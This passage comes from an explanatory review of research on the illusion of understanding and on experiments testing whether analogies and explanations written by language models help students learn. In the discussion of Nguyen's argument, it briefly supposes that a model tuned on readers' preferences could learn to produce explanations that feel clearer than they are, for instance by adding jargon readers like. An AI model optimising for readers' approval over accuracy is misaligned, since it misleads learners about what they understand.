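Other evidence on students' ratings is mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found the same pattern in a survey: 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77 percent in classes with little. Those students were not randomly assigned, so the courses may have differed in other ways. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial in which students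 also experienced both methods, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better judges of their own learning, or that the subject matter made the difference.

So a smooth presentation doesn't always get higher ratings than a demanding one. *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019) quotes the Harvard team's broader claim that student evaluations "seem to be completely uncorrelated with actual learning". If that is right, high ratings can't show how much students learned, so they aren't a sign of poor teaching either.

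Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, advise teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. This is sensible encouragement in a well-designed class, but struggle, like a feeling of clarity, isn't reliable evidence of learning. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers found explanations with jargon harder to follow, but the circular ones gave them nothing to learn.

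### Why a clear explanation can end the search too soon

These results arise partly because people treat the ease of taking in information, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign of truth or knowledge. People are more likely to believe a statement if they have encountered it before or if it appears in a more legible font, although neither makes it more accurate. The habit is reasonable to some extent, since people often find a subject easy because they have a lot of experience with it.

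*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. It adds that trust in an authority could strengthen this illusion by leading people to mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, published in 2021, describes what may happen next. Nguyen is a philosopher, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

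1. People have limited time and can't investigate every question fully, so they need some way to decide when they have thought enough.
2. They often use their feelings for this. Confusion tells them to keep going, and a sense of clarity tells them they can stop.
3. A sense of clarity can occur without real understanding.
4. Anything that produces the feeling without the understanding can therefore make people stop before they find the flaws.

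For example, a student who finds the thermostat explanation perfectly clear has no reason to ask what the pancreas does while blood sugar is normal, and so keeps the mistaken belief that it switches on and off. Being confused would have helped the student more, because it could have prompted that question.

A false sense of clarity can involve much more than easy reading. Nguyen argues that a conspiracy theory can make its followers feel they have all the abilities that come with real understanding. Events that used to puzzle them fit together, and they can quickly explain anything new. The theory can be extremely satisfying because its inventors don't have to make it accurate.

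Most of Nguyen's examples involve people who set out to manipulate others, but the argument also applies when no one has bad intentions. Nguyen's comparison is an excellent pastry shop, which makes healthy eating harder even though its owner means no harm. Similarly, bureaucracies adopt numerical targets for good administrative reasons, but people can find the numbers so clear that they stop asking what the numbers leave out. A developer who tunes a language model on readers' preferences could likewise end up with explanations that feel clearer than they should. Cruz and Lombrozo worry specifically that models might learn to include jargon because readers like it.

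The evidence for step 2 is indirect. Nguyen presents it as a plausible hypothesis that ties together findings from psychology, sociology and history, and calls for more empirical work. The experiments on jargon and lectures fit the hypothesis, but they measured satisfaction and learning, not whether satisfied people stopped looking for information sooner.

### When the feeling is a good guide

Trout takes roughly the view that scientists should ignore the feeling of understanding altogether, since they can judge an explanation by whether it makes accurate predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit a scientific community that works on a problem for generations, but that people making everyday decisions don't have the time. They have to rely on some quick signal, so it is more useful to ask when the feeling of understanding is reliable than to ignore it.

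Nguyen cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach (2010), who concluded that fluency is a good guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones, and that it works better as the proportion of true statements rises. An invented example shows why. Suppose a reader sees 100 explanations, of which 80 are right. Three-quarters of the right ones feel clear, as do half of the wrong ones. That makes 60 right explanations and 10 wrong ones that feel clear:

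share of clear explanations that are right = 60 / (60 + 10) = 86 percent

If only 40 of the 100 explanations were right, the reader would find 30 right ones and 30 wrong ones clear, so the share of clear explanations that were right would drop to 50 percent. The reader would have the same feeling of clarity in both cases but should trust it much less in the second.

The calculation also depends on wrong explanations feeling less clear than right ones. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations are right again, but three-quarters of the wrong ones now feel clear, the same share as for the right ones. Then 60 of the 75 clear explanations are right. That is 80 percent, the same as for all the explanations, so the reader can't use the feeling of clarity to judge whether an explanation is right. This could happen with any writer, human or machine, who is equally fluent when right and when wrong. Even a correct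 explanation that feels clear may leave the reader unable to use it.

The feeling of clarity should also be more trustworthy where mistakes are easy to see. Nguyen's example is bridge-building, where a bad theory leads to bridges that fall down. With this kind of feedback, people can learn when the feeling has misled them. That is much harder with moral questions, or with scientific claims that a layperson can't check.

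Being satisfied with an explanation one doesn't fully understand isn't always a mistake, either. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that readers may treat jargon as a placeholder for knowledge that experts have, and in several of their experiments jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that scientists' own understanding may also have gaps, and that science succeeds partly because they learn to draw on what other people understand. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that every scientific explanation is incomplete, which makes it doubtful that an incomplete understanding is always an illusion. A patient can reasonably be satisfied to know that a drug lowers blood sugar and that a doctor understands how, but this becomes a problem if the patient then feels able to adjust the dose.

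People can judge their understanding more accurately after testing it by writing an explanation. In the last of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, 421 new readers judged the explanations that earlier participants had written, and the researchers compared these judgments with the writers' predictions. Among writers who had read jargon but left it out of their explanations, predictions made before writing were almost unrelated to the readers' judgments (a correlation of 0.06). For predictions made after writing, the correlation rose to 0.16. Among writers who had read plain explanations, it rose from 0.15 to 0.30.

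These improvements are modest, and the readers who judged the explanations were impressed by jargon, so their opinions are an imperfect measure of quality. The writers also had nothing to check their explanations against. A student who closes the text, explains how the body controls blood sugar, and then compares the explanation with the text can discover that some of what they thought they knew was wrong.

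## Experiments with analogies written by language models

A language model can write an analogy for almost any topic in seconds and tailor it to the reader's hobbies, but few researchers have tested whether people learn from these analogies. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test so far in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*. They had GPT-4o explain high-school science through analogies, counted the mistakes, tested students with some of the analogies, and then gave new ones to two teachers to use in class.

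### Mistakes in the analogies

The researchers took ten concepts from Chinese textbooks, five in biology and five in physics, and had GPT-4o write three analogies for each. In line with structure mapping, they prompted it to use everyday objects that have little in common with those in the concept but are related to each other in the same way. Three of the researchers checked the 30 analogies and found no errors in 16. The other 14 contained errors of four types, and some contained more than one.

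The table gives the number of analogies with each type of error, calculated from the published proportions. The examples are invented and use the thermostat analogy for blood sugar.

| Type of error | Invented example | First prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar object defies physics or common sense | "Imagine a furnace that cools the house by burning more fuel" | 8 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
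| The comparison misrepresents the concept | "The pancreas is like the furnace, because it burns glucose to keep you warm" | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| One object plays different roles | "The thermostat is the pancreas", and later "the thermostat is the liver" | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| The text contradicts itself | "The furnace turns off in a warm room, so a warm room keeps it running" | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

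The revised prompt added four rules against these errors, but it made little difference. Again only 16 of the 30 analogies were free of errors, and slightly more than before involved impossible objects. The researchers then had GPT-4o pick the best of its three attempts at each concept. Six of the ten analogies it picked were sound, including all five in biology but only one in physics. Of the other four in physics, three contained errors and one was an ordinary example rather than an analogy.

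A physics teacher whom the researchers later interviewed gave a convincing explanation for this. Some features of nuclear fission have everyday counterparts, such as a chain reaction, which is like a row of falling dominoes. But the conversion of mass into energy has no such counterpart, so a model that tries to fit the whole concept into one story has to force a comparison. Shao and colleagues add that physics teaching materials contain fewer analogies than biology ones, which would give a model fewer to learn from.

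### A test with the textbook to hand

For the test, the researchers chose four topics that the students had not yet studied. The analogies for blood sugar, the immune response and wave-particle duality (the idea that light and matter behave like both waves and particles) were sound, but for the last one students had to imagine things that don't exist. The researchers knew that the analogy for nuclear fission and fusion was wrong.

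Forty-nine first-year students, aged 15 to 17, took the test. The researchers randomly gave some of them textbook explanations of the four topics and gave the others the same explanations with an analogy printed before each one. The students had 25 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Five students left more than five questions blank, so the analysis covers 44 students, 22 from each group.

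The analogy group answered the biology questions more accurately (p = 0.042), but there was no clear difference in physics. The analogy group was more confident in both subjects. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as the correlation between them was never stronger than 0.2 within any group and topic. Confidence rose most clearly on wave-particle duality (p = 0.025), where accuracy did not rise significantly. On one blood-sugar question, the analogy group was more confident (p = 0.034), but there was no evidence of a difference in accuracy (p = 1).

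The gain in biology is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers made about 50 comparisons and treated any p-value below 0.05 as significant. They compared the groups' accuracy and confidence on the whole test and on each subject, topic and question. With that many comparisons, a couple of p-values below 0.05 could easily occur by chance, and the p-value for biology, 0.042, is only just below that threshold.

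It's also too early to conclude that analogies suit biology better than physics. Students scored higher in physics overall, which left less room for improvement, and one of the two physics analogies, on fission and fusion, contained mistakes. Some students noticed the mistakes, but the analogy group never outscored the textbook group on those questions.

All four students interviewed from the analogy group gave the same explanation, that the physics passages were short enough to understand directly, whereas the biology passages were long. One said the analogies helped to "get an overview and quickly identify key terms". If the analogies helped by giving an overview, a plain summary of the same length might have worked just as well. The experiment can't rule this out, because the textbook group had no extra text.

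The students had the material in front of them throughout, so the test measured how well they could use a text to answer questions about it. Shao and colleagues did not test whether the students could explain the immune response later without the text.

### When an analogy leaves something out

On one question about the immune response, the analogy group's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower than the textbook group's. According to the textbook, certain cells, such as B cells, recognize antigens (molecules that the immune system reacts to), and plasma cells then release antibodies that eliminate the antigens. GPT-4o's analogy covered only the second step, and the wrong answers suggest that some students thought plasma cells recognize antigens.

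Nothing in the analogy was false, and the researchers had put it in their best category. The problem seems to have come from how students used it. Two of the four interviewed students said they read the analogy first, answered the questions, and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer already seemed clear, even though the complete explanation was on the same sheet of paper. This is close to Nguyen's prediction that a sense of clarity makes people stop looking too soon.

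A gap of 27 points is about six students out of 22, so it could be due to chance. But on two other questions about the immune response, the analogy group did better than the textbook group (p = 0.067 for each). These results fit the idea that an analogy helps with the parts of a topic it covers and can hurt with the parts it omits. Gentner and Gentner's study also fits this idea, because the water and crowd analogies for electricity helped with different questions.

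Omissions are harder to fix than errors, because a better model should make fewer errors, but any analogy leaves out part of its target. Shao and colleagues suggest that a self-study program should follow an analogy with questions that send students back to the textbook and exercises that expose the analogy's limits, but they didn't test this. They concluded that GPT-4o's analogies were not suitable for students working without a teacher.

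### Teachers as editors

Shao and colleagues next studied what happens when the analogies reach students through a teacher. They first showed the analogies to the physics teacher and a biology teacher at the same school. Both found them vivid but thought many were unnecessary or too complicated, and they advised comparing only one aspect of a concept at a time. The researchers changed their prompts accordingly and generated 13 new analogies for the following week's lessons.

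The teachers used six of the analogies and edited three of those. The physics teacher replaced a jigsaw puzzle with the pixels of a display screen because students know screens better. The biology teacher changed security guards who eliminate intruders to guards who capture them, which is closer to what guards do.

The biology teacher rejected an analogy comparing proteins that speed up reactions to a high-speed elevator, because elevators carry things and the same lesson already compared proteins that carry things to a conveyor belt. Someone checking each analogy separately for errors could easily have missed the problem, because the confusion arises only when students see both.

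Each teacher taught two classes of 25 students with similar entrance-exam scores, one with the analogies and one with the usual lessons. The physics teacher reported that the analogy class scored nearly 20 percent higher on a ten-question homework assignment. That class had learned to think of average velocity as a film and instantaneous velocity as a snapshot, while the other class had confused the two. In biology, most of the analogy class correctly summarized what proteins do, while many students in the other class copied phrases from the textbook. The biology teacher saw no clear difference on simpler topics.

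These results are encouraging but could have several causes. The teachers chose the analogies, knew which class had them, and reported the outcomes themselves. With only one class in each group, any other difference between the classes that week could have affected the homework. The comparison lessons did not use analogies, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o's analogies were better than ones the teachers might have thought of. The biology teacher disliked the model's analogy of mixing building materials for how amino acids join together, and invented a better one about knocking down the walls between classrooms.

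The researchers later built a tool that generates analogies for lesson planning, and six teachers used it for a week. Each teacher marked between 40 and 80 percent of its analogies as useful, worth refining or at least inspiring, and discarded the rest as useless. Students new to a topic lack the subject knowledge that lets teachers quickly tell which analogies to ignore.

### Analogies tailored to the reader

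An analogy fails if the reader doesn't understand what the new idea is being compared to. A language model can avoid this by choosing a comparison to something the reader already knows. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices*, tested this idea with 60 adults recruited online. The participants learned about two artificial intelligence techniques: linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used to recognize images.

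The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The control group read standard explanations with generic analogies from a free online course. The other group read material with analogies that GPT-4 had tailored to their interests and background knowledge. Both groups took a quiz before and after reading.

The tailored analogies showed no advantage on the quiz, where scores rose by 2.64 points in the control group and 2.56 in the personalized group. The personalized group nevertheless said they had grasped the ideas faster, felt more confident about explaining them, and could recall them better. They also enjoyed the material more. Cao and colleagues interpret the self-reported recall as a sign of better long-term memory, but self-reports don't test what people remember.

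Participants also explained the concepts in their own words, and experts who teach AI marked these explanations. Here the results were mixed.

| Experts' criterion | Average gain, generic analogies | Average gain, personalized analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1.07 | 1.76 |
| Accuracy | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Application | 0.72 | 1.84 |

These marks are the best evidence for personalization, because applying an idea is closer to real understanding than recognizing the right option in a quiz. If the difference is real, a multiple-choice quiz may not have detected it. But the personalized group's accuracy improved slightly less, and a person can write a fluent explanation with a good example and still get details wrong.

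The statistics also call for some caution. For each group, the paper gives the same number, apart from a minus sign, for the quiz gain and its test statistic. This repetition is probably a mistake. The paper's enjoyment figures match a sample of 37 people, not 60. Because the control group had analogies too, the experiment compares tailored analogies with generic ones. It can't show how either would compare with a plain explanation, although Cao and colleagues sometimes describe it as if it did.

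*Learning in Context* (2025) reported a more positive test result. Participants spent 45 minutes on either a standard course module or one that a language model had adapted to them, then immediately took a knowledge test. The group with the adapted module scored significantly higher and rated the experience more highly. Participants often mentioned examples and analogies that related to their own lives and studies. However, the model had also personalized other parts of the course content, so it is unclear how much the analogies contributed.

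Ye and Wu (2025), in *Can LLMs Teach Human Learners to Understand Concepts Through Analogies?*, describe a similar approach in which a model adapts its analogies to a student's profile and the student then answers multiple-choice questions. They report initial findings of better engagement and comprehension. But their method allows the students to be either simulated or real, so these findings are weak evidence about how people learn.

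### AI analogies compared with people's own

Tosun and İlkörücü (2025), in *The Effect of Researcher-Designed and ChatGPT-Generated Analogies*, studied 65 sixth-graders in Türkiye who were learning about the respiratory system. One group had lessons with analogies from ChatGPT, another had lessons with analogies the researchers had written, and a third had ordinary lessons. Both analogy groups did better than the third group on an achievement test, and the difference between the two analogy groups was not significant.

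The study was too small to show that the two kinds of analogy were equally good. With about 22 students in each group, a difference would have had to be around 0.7 SD to count as significant, and few changes in teaching have an effect that large. The study also did not assign students at random. Still, it suggests that lessons with ChatGPT's analogies can work about as well as other lessons with analogies, at least when an adult plans the lesson.

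Students can also write their own analogies. Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics*, analysed responses from 839 students, most of them future engineers, at a large US university. The topic was the Morse potential curve, a graph of how the energy of a pair of atoms changes with the distance between them. The energy is lowest at the distance where attraction and repulsion balance. Students explained the curve as they would to a second-grader, then had an AI do the same.

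Only 323 of the students' explanations contained an analogy, compared with 806 of the AI's. But when the researchers asked students to explain the curve through something from their everyday lives, 805 of them produced an analogy, with sources ranging from basketball to beekeeping. So the students could think of analogies but often didn't unless someone asked.

Sirnoorkar and colleagues counted analogies but did not test whether anyone learned from them. Some of their examples suggest why the count alone isn't very informative. In one AI explanation, the atoms are two friends playing tug-of-war, who feel happier as they move closer until they find the perfect distance. The analogy leaves out the repulsion between atoms at close range, which is why they stop there and is half of what the curve shows.

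The students' analogies also had faults, but these could show a teacher what a student had misunderstood. One student compared the curve to the plot of a story, with the climax at the point where potential energy "peaks". The energy is at its lowest there, so the student seems to have had the curve upside down. An AI-written analogy, even a perfect one, would not have revealed this mistake. Several students also said they found the task hard because they did not understand the curve well enough to explain it. Someone who asks a chatbot for an analogy misses this chance to notice gaps in their own understanding.

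An earlier study, *Like a Nesting Doll* (Bernstein, Denny and colleagues, 2024), collected 385 analogies that first-year computing students in New Zealand had ChatGPT write in 2023. The students were learning about recursion, in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of it, and had to explain a short function that prints a word backwards. They could choose the topic of the analogy, but only 226 of their requests named one, and ChatGPT picked the topic for the rest.

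Students liked the exercise. In a random sample of 150 comments, only eight contained anything negative, and some students said the analogies finally made recursion clear. But the study collected only their opinions and left the effect on learning to future research. One student chose an analogy in which a Pokémon trainer collects balls with letters inside and later opens them in reverse order. The student liked its simplicity and thought it gave a good general idea. The analogy explains why the letters come out backwards but omits the main point of the lesson, that the function calls itself.

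### Newer models

All the experiments that name their model or the date of their data used systems that are now old, even the recently published ones. Tosun and İlkörücü's article appeared in December 2025, but the lessons took place in the 2023–24 school year. Sirnoorkar and colleagues published in November 2025 but used data from spring 2024. GPT-4o's 14 faulty analogies out of 30 are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would make such mistakes.

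More recent studies have asked people to judge analogies. In *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026), seven graduate students scored analogies for 15 concepts and ranked them by how useful they seemed for learning. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people rated word analogies ("A is to B as C is to what?") produced by six models, including GPT-5-mini, and by humans. Neither study tested whether the analogies helped anyone understand a new concept, and no published experiment appears to have tested this with the leading models of 2026.

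## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Researchers have tested ordinary explanations from language models on larger groups than they have tested analogies. In most of these experiments, people practise the same kinds of problem with different explanations or feedback.

### Explanations compared with answers alone

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) reports one of the first large experiments of this kind. About 1,200 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, practised two problems in the style of the SAT, a US college admissions test. After a one-minute break, they answered two similar new problems without help.

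EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup* describes the six versions of the practice session. Everyone saw the correct answers to the practice problems. Some people saw only the answers, some also read an explanation that GPT-4 wrote without special instructions, and others also read one that GPT-4 wrote when prompted to act as a tutor. In each group, some people tried each problem before seeing the answer, and the rest saw the answer first.

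An invented problem shows how the two kinds of explanation differed. A driver travels to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns at 60. What is the average speed for the whole trip? An explanation without special instructions might give a formula:

average speed = 2ab / (a + b) = (2 × 30 × 60) / 90 = 40

The tutor prompt for GPT-4 included instructions to avoid solutions that require memorization and to make up convenient values for unknown numbers. For example, if the town is 60 miles away, the trip out takes two hours and the trip back takes one, so the driver covers 120 miles in three hours, an average of 40 miles an hour.

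People who read an explanation did better on the new problems than people who saw only answers. The benefit was largest for those who tried the practice problems first, but Kumar and colleagues saw the same trend among those who read the explanation first. The tutor prompt made little difference. Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, said in a talk that the evidence for it was only "directional".

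The explanations seem to have worked by teaching people a method. About half of those who had read one used its strategy on the test, while 72 percent of those who had seen only answers guessed or did something else. In this experiment, readers of explanations also correctly felt that they had learned more.

The experiment can't show how long the benefit lasted, since the test came a minute after practice. It also covered only four types of multiple-choice problem. EdTech Evolved found the design sound but notes that the researchers were working for Microsoft, which has an interest in the success of AI.

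### An experiment in which explanations added little

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, got a less encouraging result with a much newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked people online to write an equation for a farmer who has 200 feet of fencing and wants a rectangular enclosure beside a river, with no fence on the river side. One correct answer is x + 2y = 200. They studied 400 US adults who could not yet write such an equation, and the 470 people who answered correctly did not continue.

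The others practised on three different fences: one with a gate, one with internal dividers and one made of materials at different prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one type of feedback:

- the correct equation and nothing else
- the correct equation with a generic explanation and a labelled diagram
- the same explanation and diagram, plus two or three sentences from the model about any mistake the person had made
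- Socratic tutoring, a chat in which the model asked questions to lead the person to the right equation, and gave the answer only after six unsuccessful replies

For example, one participant had to describe a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, and wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out a whole side. The tutor first asked for the perimeter without any gate, and the participant correctly gave 2x + 2y. When the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant removed the whole side again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

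Participants made 206 errors and reached the correct equation with the tutor's help after 131 of them (64 percent). Everyone then took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. One had a missing side, like the farmer's fence, and one combined two missing sides with a gate and different prices. The table shows average scores, along with practice times and ratings.

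| | Answer only | Generic explanation | Personalized explanation | Socratic tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of practised problems | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Missing side | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Combined problem | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Helpfulness of feedback (out of 6) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

On the harder versions of the practised problems, the Socratic group scored 9 points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two explanation groups. Asher and colleagues had registered a prediction that Socratic tutoring would not improve learning, so bias towards their own hypothesis can't explain this result. But the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The Socratic group's lead was also smaller over the generic-explanation group (6 points) than over the personalized-explanation group (12 points).

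The advantage disappeared on the two questions that were less like the practice problems. All the groups improved on the missing-side question, from an average of 15 percent before practice to 64 percent after, although none of the practice problems had a missing side. Asher and colleagues credit practice with feedback, which everyone received. Part of the rise may have occurred because the researchers had selected people who had just got this type of question wrong, and some of them would probably have got it right on a second try anyway. On the combined problem, the group that saw only answers had the highest average, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

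Neither kind of explanation reliably improved scores compared with the answer alone, though readers valued the explanations. People who received personalized explanations rated their feedback 4.8 out of 6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.2 for people who saw only answers. On harder versions of the practised problems, however, the first group scored 42 percent and the second 41 percent. The Socratic group gave the highest ratings and had the highest scores on those problems. Socratic tutoring probably helped and the personalized explanations probably didn't, but the ratings alone would not have shown this.

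The Socratic group also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long. The extra time makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the other groups might have learned as much if they had spent another six minutes on new problems. Asher and colleagues did not test this.

It isn't clear which part of the tutoring helped. The tutor broke problems into smaller questions, let people try again and encouraged them. It also stepped in after every attempt, whereas chatbot tutors such as Khanmigo usually wait for students to ask. Asher and colleagues think the most important part was correcting one's own errors. Within the Socratic group, each corrected error was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher on the harder versions of the practised problems. But quick learners would probably correct more errors and score higher anyway, so this correlation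 is weak evidence for their view.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The results are less contradictory than they look, because the second experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. The smallest difference between two groups that would count as significant is roughly:

smallest significant effect = 1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) SD

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, 101 people saw only answers and 200 read one of the two kinds of explanation, so the formula gives about 0.24 SD. Kumar and colleagues compared about 400 people with about 800, if their six groups were equal in size, which gives about 0.12 SD. Wittwer and Renkl's pooled estimate of the benefit of explanations, 0.16 SD, lies between the two. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the explanation groups averaged 4 points (about 0.11 SD) more than the answer-only group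 on the harder versions of the practised problems. A small real benefit of explanations would therefore fit both experiments.

The type of answer probably matters too. A person who sees that the driver's average speed is 40 miles an hour learns nothing about how to work it out. But the equation 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 shows the method, which is to start with the full perimeter and subtract the gate. Someone who wrote x + 2y = 500 can compare the two equations and spot the mistake. The correct answers in the fence experiment therefore already showed some of what an explanation would, which left less for the explanation to add. Neither experiment tested this idea, but a new one easily could by showing some people only a final number and others the equation.

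The participants also differed. Asher and colleagues excluded anyone who could already solve a basic fence problem, and suggest that beginners may not know enough to use an explanation. Kumar and colleagues did not select for beginners. If this accounts for the different results, explanations may help beginners least, even though they need them most. Asher and colleagues were surprised by their result, because they cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which detailed feedback usually did better than correct answers alone.

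Two other differences can't explain the disagreement. The fence experiment used a newer model, so poor writing is unlikely to have caused the weaker result. Everyone in that experiment also tried each problem before seeing any feedback, the order that worked best for Kumar and colleagues.

### Explanations with mistakes in them

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues used explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read these explanations learned less than people who read correct ones but more than people who saw only the correct answer. This suggests that a flawed explanation can be better than none, though the ranking alone doesn't show that each difference is statistically significant.

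The average-speed problem suggests how this could happen. Suppose the explanation correctly gives the total distance as 120 miles and the total time as three hours, but a division error makes the average speed 45 mph instead of 40. A reader could still learn to choose a convenient distance and divide the total distance by the total time. On the next problem, the reader would do the division, so the model's error wouldn't affect the answer.

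Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, tested higher error rates. They gave 252 learners twelve maths problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of it, and a fourth group received no feedback.

Learners whose feedback was always wrong and learners whose feedback was always right both improved more than those with no feedback. Those with constant errors also spent more time on the problems and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. That is possible, but the group with errors in half its feedback did not show a significant gain. Occasional errors may be harder to notice than constant ones, or the pattern may be due to chance, since each group had only about 63 people.

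Two features of this experiment made it easier for wrong feedback to look useful. The comparison group received no feedback, whereas Kumar and colleagues' comparison group saw correct answers. The questions after practice were also the same as those before it, so the experiment did not test whether learners could solve new problems.

Teaching with deliberate mistakes has a longer history. In research on erroneous worked examples, students typically look for the error in a flawed solution and correct it. Nagashima (2026) cites this research as evidence that wrong information doesn't necessarily harm learning, but warns that a model's errors may do harm if students don't notice them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help usually doesn't know there is a mistake to find. Steinbach and colleagues found that learners who already knew more were better at recognizing inaccurate feedback, so beginners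 are probably most at risk.

These results can't be assumed to hold for every kind of error, because none of the experiments on maths feedback tested false statements about concepts. A solution with a wrong sum can still show a correct method. But if an explanation of blood sugar states that the pancreas releases no insulin while glucose is normal, the false statement is what the student learns. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with analogies, some students seemed to pick up a false belief about plasma cells even from a text that had only left out a step.

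Developers can also reduce calculation errors before a student sees them. According to The Hechinger Report, Pardos and Bhandari had an early version of ChatGPT solve each algebra problem ten times and kept the most common answer. The error rate fell from 25 percent to zero in basic algebra and from 47 to 2 percent in intermediate algebra. In their published experiment, ChatGPT's help produced learning gains equivalent to those from help written by human tutors.

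### Personalized and varied explanations

Unlike a textbook, a language model can respond to a reader's own mistake. This personalization could help beginners, who may be bad at working out which part of a generic explanation applies to them. But it may be unnecessary if people who have just made an error already know roughly what to look for and can find it in a generic explanation.

Asher and colleagues' results support the second argument, but their experiment did not directly compare the two kinds of text. The personalized group read the full generic explanation followed by extra sentences, which may have repeated what they had already read or given them more to take in. An explanation that covered only the reader's mistake might work better, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large benefit. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, analogies tailored to readers' interests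 did not improve quiz scores either.

Another approach is to explain the same thing from several angles. Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this with 971 first-year engineering students in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*. The topic was recursion, where a function calls itself. For each piece of code, students read three explanations by GPT-4o. In the generic version, the researchers asked the model three times what the code did. In the diverse version, one explanation described what the code did, another the concept behind it, and the third the program's goal.

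Multiple-choice scores were about the same with either version, and nearly 90 percent or higher, which left little room for improvement. Students also answered questions in their own words, for example by comparing recursion with a loop. On these questions, students with diverse explanations scored about 8 points higher for all three pieces of code (48 percent against 40, 66 against 58, and 70 against 62).

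This pattern is promising but not yet reliable. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095), though it would have been without the correction (p of about 0.03). The analysis also excluded students who answered in too little detail, which left 785 of the 971. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure students' prior knowledge of recursion, although random assignment should have made the groups similar on average.

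The two sets of explanations were also more alike than their names suggest. All three diverse explanations of a function that adds up a list of numbers, for example, cover how it works through the list from the end. A stronger contrast might have produced a clearer difference. There was no group without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either version helped. Students rated the two as equally helpful, so they didn't notice any improvement the diverse explanations may have made to their answers.

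### When learners write the explanation

A language model can also respond to explanations that learners write. Self-explanation tends to help people learn, but it takes time they could spend solving more problems. It is also hard to give feedback on free text, and an earlier tutoring program needed hundreds of handwritten rules to do so.

In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of practising calculus for an hour. After solving each problem, 28 people wrote an explanation of the answer and received feedback from a model, 35 chose an explanation from a menu, and 29 went straight to the next problem. If someone in the first group wrote that a function had no slope at a point "because it is what it is", the model would tell them to mention something like a sharp corner. If the person made two unsuccessful attempts, the model supplied its own explanation.

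All three groups did about equally well on ordinary problems afterwards, even though the people who wrote explanations had practised only 17 problems on average, compared with 59 for the group that didn't explain anything. But explaining had no advantage over doing more problems in the same time.

One unusual type of question described a function in two pieces, left out information about its slope, and asked whether the function was differentiable (had a single slope) at a given point. The right answer was that there wasn't enough information. On these questions, people who had practised writing explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher for their reasoning than the group that hadn't explained anything (p = 0.030). They also chose the right answer more often, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.183).

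Recognizing that a question can't be answered is a good test of understanding, since it is difficult to do by following a memorized procedure. But the group that wrote explanations may have scored higher because they had learned which kinds of phrases got a green label during practice, rather than because they understood the calculus better. GPT-5.1 marked the written explanations on the test using the same scale that determined the feedback during their hour of practice.

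Chen and colleagues compared the model's marks with those of human markers on explanations from an earlier trial, and its marks agreed well with the human consensus. That shows the marks were reasonable overall, but people with practice at this style of answer could still have had an advantage. The experiment was also small, and more than half of those who passed the initial screening dropped out, though at similar rates in each group.

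### Explaining what experts can't put into words

The experiments so far tested explanations of mathematics or code, whose rules are already written down. Much of what experts know isn't written down, because they often can't say how they make decisions. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could infer this knowledge from what experts do.

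The skill was replying to a child who has made a mistake in maths. In one conversation, a pupil works out 6 times 9 plus 2 as 99. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 such conversations, each with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert teacher, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. It produced eight steps, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort". For comparison, they used a three-step framework from an earlier study that interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to reply.

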